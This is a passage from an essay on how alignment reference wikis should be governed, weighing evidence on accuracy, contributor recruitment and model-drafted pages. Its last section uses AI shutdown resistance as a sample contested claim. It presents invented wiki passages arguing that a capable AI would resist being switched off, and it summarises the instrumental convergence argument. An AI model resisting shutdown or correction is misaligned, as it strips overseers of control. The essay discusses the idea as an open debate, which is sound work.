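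Somebody also has to settle disputes. Wikipedia's requests for comment need far more volunteers than an alignment forum has, but a small team can resolve a disagreement over two debate tags in an afternoon. Users can also see some of this process, since each tag has a public edit history and LessWrong displays who voted on which tags.

The arrangement works less well for someone who disagrees with the community itself. A critic who loses a vote can appeal only to the site's staff, who belong to the same community as the voters. The FAQ says the staff might create other ways to resolve disputes if tagging became heavily used, or share their authority with other moderators. Until they do, an outsider's criticism stays on a page only if the staff are willing to protect it from users with more karma.

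## Whether expert control makes pages more accurate

Most readers care more about whether a reference page is reliable than about who controls it. Supporters of editorial curation think experts make pages more accurate, but the evidence suggests that experts help more with some kinds of unreliability than with others.

### False, missing and outdated

A page on corrigibility might define the term wrongly, or define it correctly but leave out the main objection to the idea. It might also be outdated because it still contains the sentence "nobody has tested this on a real AI system" years after somebody did.

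An expert can often spot a false statement by reading the page. A reader has to know what else belongs on the page to notice an omission. People who check only new edits will miss statements that have become outdated, because the facts changed and the page did not.

| Design | Who or what catches a false statement | Who or what catches an omission | Who or what catches an outdated statement |
|---|---|---|---|
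| Author ownership | The author, or a reader who complains | The author, or someone who writes a lens | The author, if still interested |
| Editorial curation | Reviewers, before publication | Editors, who can commission the missing text | A revision schedule, if the editors enforce it |
| Open editing under sourcing rules | Contributors who watch for changes and ask for sources | Anyone with a published source | Anyone who notices and can cite a newer source |
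| Forum editing | Users who know the literature | Users, who can add text or tag a missing post | Users, helped by newer posts under the same tag |

Wikipedia's routine defenses mostly respond to edits. *Adding evidence of the effects of treatments into relevant Wikipedia pages* (2020) lists watchlists that notify contributors when someone changes a page, a public list of recent changes, automated scripts, filters on certain pages, and protection for controversial pages. These probably stop a lot of vandalism, but they won't flag a sentence that nobody has edited in years.

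LessWrong users can react to particular passages of a wiki page, a feature that arrived with the Arbital import. They can also create red links, which point to pages that nobody has written yet. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* describes how Arbital's writers used these links to mark concepts that still needed an explanation. Red links are an easy way to record omissions, but only if someone already knows about the missing concept.

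Editors can also schedule revisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia schedules them every four or five years, and the Longterm Wiki schedules them through its software. Four years is much too long between revisions of a page about what AI agents can do, though it may be fine for an entry on Kant.

### Nature's comparison of 2005

The best-known comparison of expert and open editing is a piece of journalism. In December 2005 the journal Nature published *Internet encyclopaedias go head to head*, in which Jim Giles compared science entries from Wikipedia and Encyclopædia Britannica. Nature's staff chose the subjects in advance to cover a wide range of disciplines, took the entries from the two websites, and sent 50 pairs to experts on those subjects. The reviewers didn't know which entry came from which encyclopedia. They returned 42 usable reviews, and Nature's news team turned their comments into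 counts:

| | Wikipedia | Britannica |
|---|---|---|
| Factual errors, omissions and misleading statements | 162 | 123 |
| Average per entry | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Serious errors, such as misinterpreting an important concept | 4 | 4 |

The worst entry was on Dmitry Mendeleev, the chemist who helped create the periodic table. A historian who had written a book about him found 19 errors in Wikipedia's version and 8 in Britannica's. The errors ranged from calling Mendeleev the 14th child in his family, when he was the 13th, to Wikipedia's incorrect account of how his work related to John Dalton's.

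In *Fatally Flawed* (2006), Encyclopædia Britannica demanded that Nature retract its comparison of Britannica with Wikipedia. The company objected to the headline, which claimed that Wikipedia "comes close" to Britannica, even though Wikipedia had a third more errors. It also objected to the texts Nature had sent to reviewers. The reviewer on lipids received only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article, and then reported omissions that the rest of the article covered. For the aldol reaction in organic chemistry, Nature had joined passages from two articles. Other texts came from a yearbook and a student encyclopedia.

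Britannica's editors also thought that many of the supposed errors weren't errors. Nature hadn't checked its reviewers' claims, and one reviewer had wrongly corrected the spelling of the Italian town of Crotone. Some omissions were editorial choices, such as describing an industrial process in words without giving its chemical equation.

Nature (2006) refused to retract the article. Its editors replied that they had compared what the two encyclopedias' websites offered on each topic, and had used excerpts from both in a small number of cases. They accepted that some reviewers might have been wrong, but saw no reason why mistakes by blind reviewers would favor either encyclopedia. They noted that Britannica had disputed fewer than half of the reviewers' points.

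Nature's reply is more convincing about mistaken corrections than about excerpts. An encyclopedia that covers a subject in one long article is at a greater disadvantage when a reviewer sees only the introduction, even if the reviewer doesn't know which encyclopedia it came from. If Britannica was right about every error it disputed, and the reviewers made no mistakes about Wikipedia, at least 62 of Britannica's 123 errors would remain, and Wikipedia's total could be up to 2.6 times as high. If the reviewers were wrong equally often about both, the original ratio would stand.

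Britannica also complained, correctly, that the totals gave minor and serious errors the same weight. But Nature had counted the serious errors separately and found no difference between the two encyclopedias.

The totals are less useful for deciding what experts contribute, because they combine false statements with omissions. Reviewers didn't consider how quickly each encyclopedia updated its entries, which the information scientist Michael Twidale regarded as Wikipedia's greatest strength. Error counts also don't measure clarity, and several reviewers found the Wikipedia entry poorly structured and confusing, which a good editor could have fixed.

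Hill and Shaw report that researchers have since repeated the 2005 comparison with larger samples, with results suggesting that Wikipedia typically surpasses general encyclopedias like Britannica over time. The gap found in 2005 is therefore poor evidence about either encyclopedia today.

### Drug pages and internal contradictions

Later medical studies separate false statements from omissions more clearly. *Accuracy and Completeness of Drug Information in Wikipedia* (2014) compared articles on 100 drugs, mainly in the German edition, with standard pharmacology textbooks. The articles were 99.7 percent accurate but only 83.8 percent complete. Completeness was highest for what a drug treats, at 91.3 percent, and lowest for how the body absorbs and processes it, at 68 percent. Results for the English edition were similar.

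This design treats the textbooks as correct, so it can't reveal their mistakes or count newer information in Wikipedia's favor. Still, on these figures, a student would have been far more likely to miss something than to read something false.

An earlier study by Clauson and colleagues compared Wikipedia with Medscape Drug Reference, a database for clinicians. *Wikipedia: A Key Tool for Global Public Health Promotion* (2011) reports that answers to 82.5 percent of the drug questions tested were in Medscape, compared with 40 percent in Wikipedia. Wikipedia contained few factual errors but often lacked dosages, interactions and reasons not to take a drug.

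Some of those omissions were deliberate. Wikipedia's style manual discourages listing dosages, partly because a corrupted figure could seriously hurt someone. Expert control could make it safer to include dosages, since a stranger couldn't change them.

Clauson's study has also been used to argue that openness helps pages improve. 

*Social Media* (2014), a review of medical applications, cites a finding that Wikipedia's drug pages improved over 90 days, while Medpedia, a medical wiki with a more restrictive editorial process, did not. This is a second-hand account of one small wiki, so it is only weak evidence that strict control can slow corrections.

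Researchers can also look for false statements without an expert yardstick, by checking whether an encyclopedia contradicts itself. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, built a system that takes a fact from one article and searches the rest of Wikipedia for a conflicting one. They ran it on 700 randomly chosen facts. It flagged 44, and people confirmed 23 of them:

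share of facts that another fact contradicts = 23 / 700 ≈ 3.3 percent

The margin of error runs from 1.6 to 5.0 percent, and the true figure may be higher because the system can miss contradictions. The rate was highest in history, at 17.7 percent, and much lower in technology (9.4 percent) and mathematics (5.6 percent). All three are well above the overall rate, so the researchers probably calculated them on a different basis, and the order of the subjects is more informative than the exact percentages.

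Semnani and colleagues attribute some contradictions to outdated information and others to contributors not knowing what related articles contain. For example, someone could soften Yudkowsky's definition of efficiency without realizing that another page depends on it. In a small test, eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7 percent more contradictions per hour with a software system than without it. An alignment wiki with a few hundred pages could use a similar tool under any of the four designs.

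The study doesn't show that experts would do better, because nobody applied the same test to an expert-written encyclopedia. It also can't detect omissions, or a mistake that every article repeats.

### An encyclopedia without open editors

Grokipedia, which xAI launched on October 27, 2025, relies on xAI's model Grok, not on experts or open editors like Wikipedia's. Grok writes the articles and chooses their sources. Readers can suggest corrections but can't make them.

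At first, much of Grokipedia's text was still the work of Wikipedia's contributors. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, collected 883,858 articles, nearly all of them, within days of the launch and found that 56 percent carried a notice that xAI had adapted them from Wikipedia.

Two other teams compared articles on subjects that people edit heavily on Wikipedia. Yasseri and Mohammadi (2025), in *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?*, matched 17,790 pairs in November 2025. Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert (2025), in *Epistemic Substitution*, which they revised in October 2026, matched 1,000 pairs from September 2026. All three studies measured sourcing:

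| Study | Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triedman and Mantzarlis | Citations to sources that Wikipedia's contributors rate "generally reliable" | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Triedman and Mantzarlis | Citations to sources they rate "generally unreliable" | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Yasseri and Mohammadi | References per 1,000 words | 35.0 | 20.8 |
| Mehdizadeh and colleagues | Citations per 1,000 words | 34.0 | 21.8 |
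| Mehdizadeh and colleagues | Academic share of citations in science and technology articles | 35% | 25% |
| Mehdizadeh and colleagues | Corporate share of citations in science and technology articles | 11% | 19% |

Wikipedia's reliability ratings are a questionable way to judge Grokipedia, a rival created to reject Wikipedia's judgment. Triedman also does contract work for Wikimedia Enterprise, which belongs to the organization behind Wikipedia. But Triedman and Mantzarlis got a similar result with outside ratings. The websites rated least reliable made up three times as large a share of Grokipedia's citations as of Wikipedia's, though the share was tiny on both sites.

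The studies seem to disagree about academic sources. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 19 academic websites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited sites and only two among Wikipedia's. Mehdizadeh and colleagues found that academic works made up a share of citations about 2.7 times as large on Wikipedia as on Grokipedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis sorted websites, while Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified each cited work, so a scholarly book counted as academic even if the link went to Google Books. The samples and dates also differed. Classifying the work itself seems a better way to judge what supports an article.

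Fewer citations don't necessarily mean more errors. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, came closer to measuring accuracy by extracting up to ten claims from each of 1,000 Grokipedia articles. A language model then compared the claims with Wikipedia and, separately, with a selection of other websites:

| Evidence | Supported | False | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 79.1% | 1.8% | 19.1% |
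| Other selected websites | 73.4% | 1.7% | 24.9% |

The similar results from the other websites make it less likely that Grokipedia scored lower merely because it disagreed with Wikipedia. But the false rates are rough estimates. When a person checked 99 of the model's verdicts, split evenly among the three categories, they judged 24 claims false where the model had judged 33 false. Saeed and Razniewski also didn't measure omissions or give an error rate for Wikipedia, so their results can't show which encyclopedia is more accurate.

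A citation is also useful only if it supports the sentence. PolitiFact (2025) found that Grokipedia's article on the singer Feist had copied Wikipedia's text and added that her father died in May 2021. It cited a 2017 list of Canadian rock songs, which couldn't have reported his death. A Wikipedia contributor could have removed the citation immediately, while a Grokipedia reader could only suggest the change.

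xAI replaced the writers, the sourcing rules and the correction process all at once, so these studies can't isolate the effect of removing open editors. They do show that the new arrangement produced thinner sourcing, and the density of citations was still about the same in September 2026. They don't count against expert control, since Grokipedia has no expert editors who approve each article. For a wiki that uses a model to write about alignment, the sensible precaution is to have someone check that each source supports its sentence. The larger corporate share matters here too, because AI companies publish so much of the evidence about their own systems.

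### How Arbital's pages have aged

A page that an expert wrote without errors can still become outdated. By the time LessWrong imported Arbital's pages, people were using "misgeneralization" for what Arbital called a "context disaster", and LessWrong had to explain this in its list of recommended pages.

A reviewer might find no false statements on the old page, and the question behind the term hasn't changed. But a student who searches for "misgeneralization" may not find the page, and one who finds it through a search engine may never see the note on LessWrong's list.

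Other pages on the import post's list will probably go out of date at different rates. A guide to Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence, can stay correct indefinitely. The list also includes an introduction to economics for AI researchers who worry about unemployment. The standard concepts in that introduction may stay accurate, but an editor would need to check any assumptions about what AI can do.

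LessWrong's higher bar for editing these pages protects them from careless changes but may also discourage the small updates they need. A dated note or a new lens could add current terminology without altering the author's words.

LessWrong preserved Arbital's reading paths and prerequisite lists in a limited, read-only form, and hadn't made them available for new pages at the time of the import. Someone who wrote a better introduction to misgeneralization couldn't use these features to add it to an old reading path.

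### How far these results apply to alignment

Nobody appears to have published a blind error count for alignment pages, whether on Arbital, LessWrong, AISafety.info or Wikipedia. The case for or against expert control in alignment therefore rests on evidence from other subjects.

The findings of the drug studies probably apply best to definitions and established results. They suggest that open contributors can avoid most false statements when good sources exist, and that experts are more useful for noticing what is missing. This supports having editors who commission pages, even on a site where anyone can edit. But alignment has no equivalent of pharmacology's standard textbooks, which both contributors and reviewers can consult, so its open contributors would probably make more mistakes, and reviewers would find it harder to prove that they were mistakes.

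Alignment pages also have fewer people watching them than the heavily edited articles in the Grokipedia studies, so a mistake could survive for years, as the hoax article on the "Bicholim conflict" did on Wikipedia. Expert review before publication would help, but any mistake it missed could also survive for a long time on a curated page with hardly any readers.

Britannica's record is a poor guide to what a small group of alignment editors could achieve. The company described working with thousands of contributors and advisers, while AISafety.info hired up to five full-time editors for its three-month fellowship. A team that small might write excellent pages but be unable to recheck them all every few months. Medical comparisons are also of little use for this problem, because the basic facts about an established drug change much more slowly than the abilities of AI systems.

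Contested claims are even harder to score. One of Nature's reviewers objected to Britannica's use of "early *Homo sapiens*" and wanted "*Homo heidelbergensis*" instead. Britannica replied that specialists disagree about how to classify these fossils. Alignment reviewers might likewise mark a sentence as misleading because it is more optimistic or pessimistic about solving the problem than they are. Hiding the site's name wouldn't prevent this, because the reviewers would be reacting to the position on the page.

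## Who writes and who keeps pages up to date

Rechecking a few hundred alignment pages every few months takes many hours, and both Arbital and the EA Forum's wiki struggled to find people to do it. One common explanation is that wikis make editing too difficult or restrict it too much. Another is that few people will do anonymous work that earns them no credit.

### Arbital's dozen writers

Arbital's team tried hard to recruit writers in 2016 by inviting people to explain mathematics intuitively, holding a writing party, and building a small community in a chat channel. Andreev recalled in 2018 that about a dozen regular users wrote a few pages every week at the site's height. Arbital had roughly 50 to 200 readers a day, most of whom came through a redirect from Yudkowsky's older guide to Bayes' theorem. Andreev warned that his memory of dates was fuzzy, but three colleagues, including Yudkowsky,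 reviewed his account.

People were enthusiastic when the Arbital team described the idea, but Andreev slowly realized that they all wanted to read such explanations and almost none of them would write any, even if they could. He met the same reaction when Arbital switched to hosting debates, and admitted that he was no more willing to do the work himself. Writers also wanted readers, but the site couldn't attract readers without good content, or get good content without writers. Andreev thought he should have recruited bloggers who could bring an audience.

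Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had designed incentives for writers from the start, but the team ran out of time before building them. He hadn't expected the versions they released to attract many users. Arbital's record therefore can't show whether his incentives would have worked.

Qiaochu Yuan, one of the people who turned Arbital down, was invited to write about mathematics in 2016 and made only a handful of minor edits. He later explained that he found it almost too easy to write for Math Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. He gets a topic from each question, can see what the reader is confused about, and is thanked or voted up for his answer. Writing for Arbital seemed more like writing for Wikipedia, where he would have to choose the topic, wouldn't know whom he was helping, and would get no credit.

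Yuan also disliked writing explanations as connected pages. If he wrote only a few of them, readers would need to understand other people's pages, which he hadn't checked, and he would have to adopt their framing of the subject. If he wrote all of them, he would have to remember what an imaginary reader had learned from every earlier page. He thought he would have felt differently if someone had asked him to explain logarithms to Alice, then to Bob, then to Charlie.

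Yuan's objection to depending on other people's pages supports author ownership, but his objection to writing the whole series counts against it, because giving each writer complete control also means more work for each writer. His objections are only partly about credit, and they aren't about permission to edit.

### A paid editor and a month of prizes

The EA Forum's wiki was much easier to join, since anyone with a forum account could edit it. Stafforini, its paid editor, asked for an outside assessment of whether he should continue. Sempere (2021), in *External Evaluation of the EA Wiki*, reported Stafforini's own count of who had written its text by that September:

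| Source of the text | Words | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stafforini | 65,000 | 57% |
| Imported from EA Concepts, an earlier project | 32,000 | 28% |
| Volunteers | 18,000 | 16% |
| Total | 115,000 | |

The forum had tried to attract more volunteers that spring with a month-long editing festival. It offered at least a dozen prizes of $100 or more and promised to list every contributor by name. Sempere then counted the wiki edits of the people who took part. Stafforini had made 2,142 and Michael Aird, a researcher, had made 734. The next most active participant had made 49. Stafforini and Aird made about 91 percent of the edits in the count, 34 others made the remaining 299, and more than 100 participants made none.

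Many of those who made no edits presumably tagged posts, which the festival also encouraged and takes less effort than writing. Sempere concluded that the festival had mostly failed to produce lasting work on the articles. He also noticed that most people who did edit were already experienced forum users. Newcomers could get similar benefits from writing posts and comments.

The wiki had few readers too. Between October 2020 and October 2021 people spent about 1,800 hours on its pages. Sempere put Stafforini's working year at between 1,040 and 1,800 hours, depending on whether he worked 20 or 35 hours a week:

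hours of reading per hour of the editor's work = 1,800 / 1,800 to 1,800 / 1,040 ≈ 1.0 to 1.7

Sempere considered this a poor exchange because Stafforini was probably more experienced than most of his readers. But reading time is a rough measure of value. Someone might find the right post after 20 seconds on a page and save an afternoon of searching. Pages can also keep attracting readers after the editor stops work, so the ratio of reading time to editing time would improve every year as long as the text stayed useful.

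Sempere thought the wiki was worth funding, mainly for what it might become, but he also thought Stafforini could probably find something more valuable to do. Stafforini didn't yet find it hard to keep up with new research, but he pointed out that only a small fraction of the entries were substantial enough to need updating. He said he might run out of time once most entries had grown beyond stubs.

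### After the editor left

Stafforini no longer works on the wiki. He writes on his website's *About* page that he works for the research organization Epoch AI and is no longer active on the EA Forum.

Some of the EA Forum Wiki's pages have hardly changed in years. In February 2026, its *AI alignment* page was still the version from July 2022. The page's further reading section listed two items from 2020, including "Current work in AI alignment". Its revision list shows ten edits, all by Stafforini or a user called Leo.

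The EA Forum Wiki's *AI risk* page was more outdated. In March 2025 its text was more than three years old and still described AI systems as "usually quite narrow in their capabilities", with the game of Go as an example, although hundreds of millions of people were by then using general-purpose chatbots. Anyone with an account could have corrected the sentence in a few minutes.

Volunteers haven't completely abandoned the wiki. The user vipulnaik edited the EA Forum Wiki's *AI safety* page in August 2024, and its reading list includes work from 2023. Three pages are also too few to judge the whole wiki by. Tagging may have kept some pages useful, because new posts appear under a tag even if nobody updates the description above them. A researcher looking for recent posts might not notice that the description is out of date, but a newcomer who reads it first would be misled.

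Open editing doesn't guarantee that pages stay up to date, because someone still has to read a page, notice any errors and care enough to fix them. On a small wiki, the paid editor may be the only person who routinely does all this.

### Nupedia and the size of the crowd

Nupedia, the free encyclopedia that Jimmy Wales and Larry Sanger launched in 2000, is the best evidence that barriers to editing limit how much gets written. It sought expert authors, preferably with doctorates, and put each article through a seven-stage review. It had finished only about two dozen articles when it closed in 2003. Wikipedia began in January 2001 as a place to draft material for Nupedia, let anyone edit, and had roughly 20,000 articles by the end of that year.

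Many of those early articles were short and rough, so the totals exaggerate the difference in useful text. Still, the same founders were recruiting for both projects at about the same time, and removing the reviews greatly increased the number of articles. Seven stages of unpaid review would probably discourage alignment researchers too.

But Wikipedia could draw on almost everyone with an internet connection and an interest in something. In recent years roughly 40,000 registered users have made at least five edits a month to the English edition, down from a peak of more than 50,000 in 2007. That is a lot of editors, but a tiny share of the readership. *Motivating Experts to Contribute to Digital Public Goods* (Chen, Farzan and colleagues, 2020) put Wikipedia's traffic at more than 262 million visits a day. Even counting its other language editions, Wikipedia has well under one regular editor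 for every thousand daily visits.

Arbital had a dozen regular writers and 50 to 200 daily readers, or one writer for every 4 to 17 readers. Comparing this ratio with Wikipedia's is a bit unfair to Wikipedia, because the Arbital team had personally invited many of the writers. Even so, Arbital's trouble seems to have come more from a shortage of readers than from unusual laziness. If one visitor in a thousand becomes a regular editor, a site with 200 visitors will probably have none.

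An early administrator of the Czech Wikipedia, commenting on Andreev's account, also said that in their experience most of the encyclopedia was written by dedicated volunteers with their own hierarchy, rules and rewards, not by a random crowd. Much of the early work was translating rules and setting up ways to give feedback and resolve disputes. Arbital had someone working part-time on its community, but the administrator saw almost no sign in Andreev's account that anyone had thought about what would motivate editors.

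Wikipedia's volunteer organization also has drawbacks. According to Hill and Shaw, research shows that wikis do have hierarchies and entrenched early leaders, contrary to popular belief. An attempt to welcome newcomers with methods that had long worked in traditional organizations also seemed to have little effect on whether they stayed. An alignment wiki that anyone can edit may therefore still depend on its earliest contributors.

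### Asking experts directly

If experts won't come to a wiki on their own, its editors could ask them. Chen and colleagues tested this in 2016 by emailing 3,974 academic economists to ask for 10 to 20 minutes of feedback on Wikipedia articles in their specialty. Each economist had at least five papers in a public research archive. Software chose five or six articles for each economist by comparing Wikipedia with their recent papers.

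The researchers removed nearly every practical barrier. An economist who agreed got links to a page showing the article beside a text box, and didn't need to learn Wikipedia's formatting. A program then posted the comments on the article's talk page. Two out of three economists who saw their list of articles still didn't comment:

| Stage | Economists | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
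| Received the invitation | 3,974 | |
| Opened it | 3,346 | 84% |
| Agreed to help | 1,603 | 48% |
| Opened the list of articles | 1,513 | 94% |
| Commented on at least one | 512 | 34% |

The researchers randomly assigned each economist one of six versions of the invitation. All of them mentioned that an average Wikipedia article gets 426 views a month, and half added that the chosen articles had at least 1,000. A third of the economists were also told that the articles might cite their research. Another third were told this and promised a public acknowledgement on a page that Wikipedia's economics contributors use.

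About 45 percent of the economists who opened the plainest version of the email agreed to help. Mentioning only the larger readership made no measurable difference, but mentioning possible citations as well raised agreement to 51 percent. In 2020 Chen and colleagues described this as the appeal of a private benefit. In the journal version, *Motivating Experts to Contribute to Digital Public Goods*, Chen, Farzan and colleagues (2024) instead described the citation message as a signal that the article matched the person's expertise. Either reading is plausible, since an economist can probably improve an article that cites their papers.

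The 2024 version reports that none of the messages had a significant effect on what people contributed. Experts wrote longer and better comments when the article was closer to their research. This part of the study wasn't randomized, so some other difference between close and distant matches might explain the result. The result is still consistent with Yuan's account of why he liked answering specific questions.

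Better-known economists were more likely to refuse to comment, but those who did tended to write better comments. Alignment would have the same problem, because the few people who understand a narrow topic are often the ones everybody asks for help.

The invitation email may also matter a great deal. Two of the researchers had earlier invited 9,532 psychologists to review Wikipedia articles, and only 2 percent agreed. The economists got an email from a fellow economist, with their specialty in the subject line. The two trials differed in other ways, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from the personal approach.

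Someone also had to work the comments into the articles. Hundreds of specialists left 1,097 comments on Wikipedia's talk pages for free, but by December 2019, three years after the experiment ended, contributors had used only 114 of them, or about 10 percent. Some of the unused comments may have been unhelpful, and comments that student raters judged to be better were more likely to be used.

These rates give a rough idea of what a similar campaign could do for alignment. If somebody invited all of the roughly 600 people who work full-time in technical AI safety, and they behaved like the economists:

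people who comment = 600 × 512 / 3,974 ≈ 77

comments that change an article = 600 × 114 / 3,974 ≈ 17

Alignment researchers might respond better because many of them think the subject is urgent. A small wiki with a paid editor could incorporate far more than a tenth of the comments. Seventy-seven expert reviewers would be very valuable to such a site, but only if someone had time to turn their advice into text.

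### How much credit matters

Andreev came to believe that people would readily blog under their own names, as they were already doing. When he emailed more than 100 mathematics bloggers about moving to a new version of Arbital, a good number replied enthusiastically. He never finished that version, and the economists show how unreliable such replies can be.

Other research does suggest that recognition and an audience affect how much people write. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment on the German Wikipedia in which a symbolic award raised the share of new editors who stayed by 20 percent in the first month and 12 percent in the second. They also cite a study of the Chinese government's block of Wikipedia. Contributors outside the country could still edit the Chinese edition, but they contributed about 43 percent less once it had fewer readers.

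Neither result shows that people need a byline. Wikipedia's articles are unsigned, but its regular contributors know each other's work. The Czech administrator's daily motivations included getting feedback from other dedicated people, seeing them improve one's edits, and gradually gaining responsibility and power. These rewards depend on having enough active colleagues to notice a good edit, which a wiki with two regular writers doesn't have.

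The EA Forum tried to recognize contributors by letting users vote on wiki edits. Stafforini had expected this to increase activity and was surprised that it apparently didn't, though he hadn't checked carefully. By late 2021 Stafforini was working fewer hours, and Sempere thought this might be partly because he felt that people didn't appreciate the wiki. Sempere suggested publishing the longest articles as ordinary forum posts first, purely to make the work more rewarding.

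Author ownership is probably better at attracting new pages than at keeping them accurate, unless the site also gives authors deadlines, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does. Readers can thank an author for a new explanation of corrigibility, but hardly anyone will notice that an editor reread it a year later and changed one date. A wiki could show who last checked each page and when, which would give checkers some credit and warn readers about neglected pages.

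Arbital at first admitted only invited writers and the EA Forum's wiki was open to every user, yet each relied heavily on one person. The people planning the 2012 scholarly wiki expected this and budgeted for paid writers. Very few people know the subject, they have other work, and maintaining a reference page is nobody's job. That seems to explain these cases better and more simply than barriers or lack of credit, though both do discourage people. Changing who has authority over a page won't create more experts. Paying an editor, or asking a particular expert about a particular paragraph, at least makes someone responsible for the work.

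### Whether machines can do the work

Language models can now draft a page in minutes, but this may do little to relieve a shortage of writers, because typing seems to be a small part of the work. If Stafforini wrote 65,000 words in a working year of 1,040 to 1,800 hours, he averaged about 36 to 63 words an hour. Even allowing for the time he spent on tagging and on more than 200,000 words of private notes, most of his effort must have gone into finding sources, reading them and deciding what to include. A model can help with all of that, but then somebody has to check whether it chose well.

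The Longterm Wiki, whose software can create and improve pages, shows how much text a small team can now produce. Its *Entities & Pages* table lists 1,914 entities, such as organizations, policies and risks. Seven of the wiki's highest-rated pages total about 28,600 words, a quarter of the length of the entire EA Forum wiki in 2021.

The table also has columns for the time since each page's last update and for the risk of hallucination, meaning false statements that a model has made up. The hallucination column was blank for those seven pages. The page on AI timelines had a quality score of 95 out of 100 but was four months old, as were three of the others. That is far better than the EA Forum's *AI risk* page, which went three years without an edit. But four months is long enough for a forecast of AI progress to miss several new models, even on a site where software could revise the page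 at any time.

Thorough checking by people would be expensive. The timelines page has about 6,500 words. Suppose it makes one checkable claim every 50 words and a person needs five minutes to compare each claim with its source:

checking time = (6,500 / 50) × 5 minutes = 650 minutes ≈ 11 hours

Gertler budgeted three hours a year to maintain each article on the EA Forum's wiki. At that rate, maintaining all 1,914 entities would take about 5,700 hours a year, or roughly three full-time jobs. Many of the entities probably need only a short record, which would reduce the total, but longer pages and more frequent checks would increase it.

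Software can also do part of the checking, and it helped Wikipedia's editors find contradictions faster. But the model that checked Grokipedia's claims marked more of them false than a human reviewer did. If a maintainer's software raises false alarms like these, dismissing them will take up some of the time it saves.

So machine drafting shifts much of the shortage from writing to checking, and machine checking then reduces it. The gain should be greatest for dated experimental results, because a model can search for newer papers every week and a person can quickly compare a proposed figure with its source. It should be smaller for a page on agent foundations, where a convincing draft might contain a subtle error that only a few dozen people would recognize, and those people were already too busy to write the page.

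Models could also help with the economists' unused comments. An expert could spend 15 minutes criticizing a page, a model could turn the criticism into a proposed revision, and the expert or an editor could approve it. Experts seem most willing to do short, specific tasks like this. Wikipedia's ban on machine-written article text rules it out there, but a curated site or a forum could try it now, provided that whoever approves each revision has read the sources as well as the new paragraph.

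## How each design treats a contested claim

A language model can draft a page on whether a sufficiently capable AI will by default resist being shut down, and a person can check every citation in it, but this won't settle which side is right. People who think it will resist usually argue that an AI can't achieve its goal, whatever that is, once it is off. This is a case of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will adopt similar intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources and staying in operation. A skeptic can accept this logic for an imaginary machine that pursues one goal relentlessly, but doubt that developers will build anything like it.

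### Four versions of one claim

The four passages below are invented examples of what each design would tend to produce. To compare how evidence would affect them, suppose a laboratory later tries to shut down its most capable model 1,000 times and the model never resists.

Under author ownership, a worried author might write:

> A capable AI will resist being shut down, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct, because it can't achieve its goal once it is off. An AI that lets you switch it off is a special case, and we don't yet know how to build one.

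The author might not change any of this in response to the laboratory's result. The author could reply that the model wasn't capable enough for the result to count, or that it behaved differently because it recognized the test. Either reply might be correct, but the author alone decides whether it is good enough.

A dissenting researcher can comment, propose an edit that the author may refuse, or write a separate page. In December 2015, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano commented on Arbital's page on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an arbitrarily intelligent agent can pursue any kind of goal. Readers had voted on how likely the thesis was, and Christiano (2015) wrote that 99 percent was "clearly crazy" on the reading he thought most sensible. He also found it odd that the page gave arguments for the thesis but no plausible way it could be false.

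Christiano guessed that he was allowed to add counterarguments to the article, but doing so didn't feel natural on the site. Andreev advised him to post each objection as a comment and create a new page for anything more detailed. LessWrong had a similar problem after it took over the pages. In the comments on *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, a user who wanted to dispute part of an argument about instrumental goals complained that the comment button hid the article and showed an invitation to discuss changes to the page.

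Under editorial curation, the text might be:

> Many researchers expect that a highly capable AI would resist shutdown unless its designers prevented this, since it could achieve most goals more easily by staying on. Others doubt that future systems will pursue goals so single-mindedly. Tests on current systems can't settle the question.

When an editor has authority over a page, a dissenter writes to the editor, perhaps to argue that "many" should be "some". An editor who considered the 1,000 trials important would probably add them at the next revision. Even a fair-minded editor could leave readers unsure how many people "many" and "others" refer to, or what result would prove either group wrong.

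Open editing under sourcing rules would attribute each view to somebody:

> The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that AI systems with a wide range of goals would try to preserve themselves. The computer scientist Jane Roe disputes this, arguing that developers choose which goals a system has. In one experiment, a model complied with all 1,000 attempts to shut it down.

Roe is fictitious, and a real article would cite a source after each sentence. A dissenter with a reliable source can add it immediately, though other contributors may shorten the addition under the due weight rule. Contributors probably couldn't add the experiment until someone other than the laboratory had published an account of it. They would then add a third sentence and leave the first two unchanged, since it would still be true that Bostrom had made his argument and Roe had disputed it. Attribution keeps the article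 from becoming false, but it also means that most of the text can stay the same even when the evidence changes a lot.

On a forum, users might write:

> This tag is for posts about whether a capable AI would let us switch it off. The basic worry is that an AI can't get much done while it's off. Plenty of people here find that convincing, but the posts on shutdown tests are worth reading before you make up your mind.

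Anyone with an account could rewrite the contested claim unless the site's staff objected, or could tag a critical post so that it appeared underneath. A new result could appear on the page within hours, once someone posted about it.

### How real pages put it

Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, which Yudkowsky wrote, is more careful than the invented author's version. It starts with a large collection of possible goals, each written as a short computer program, and discards those that are impractical to compute. It then asks how often the best plan for achieving a goal belongs to some class X, such as plans that involve acquiring more resources. X is a convergent strategy if:

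share of goals whose best plan belongs to X ≥ 90 percent

The threshold is arbitrary, and nobody counts the goals. Yudkowsky requires only that, given what we believe about the world, it "sure looks like" at least 90 percent of them qualify. He says this is true of most goals, not all. An AI with a limited task and a penalty for side effects might take only the resources it needed. He also says that someone can argue against a proposed X by finding a plan outside it that works better than any obvious plan inside it.

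These caveats show that a committed author can give critics a specific position to dispute, whereas a phrase like "many researchers expect" gives them very little to dispute.

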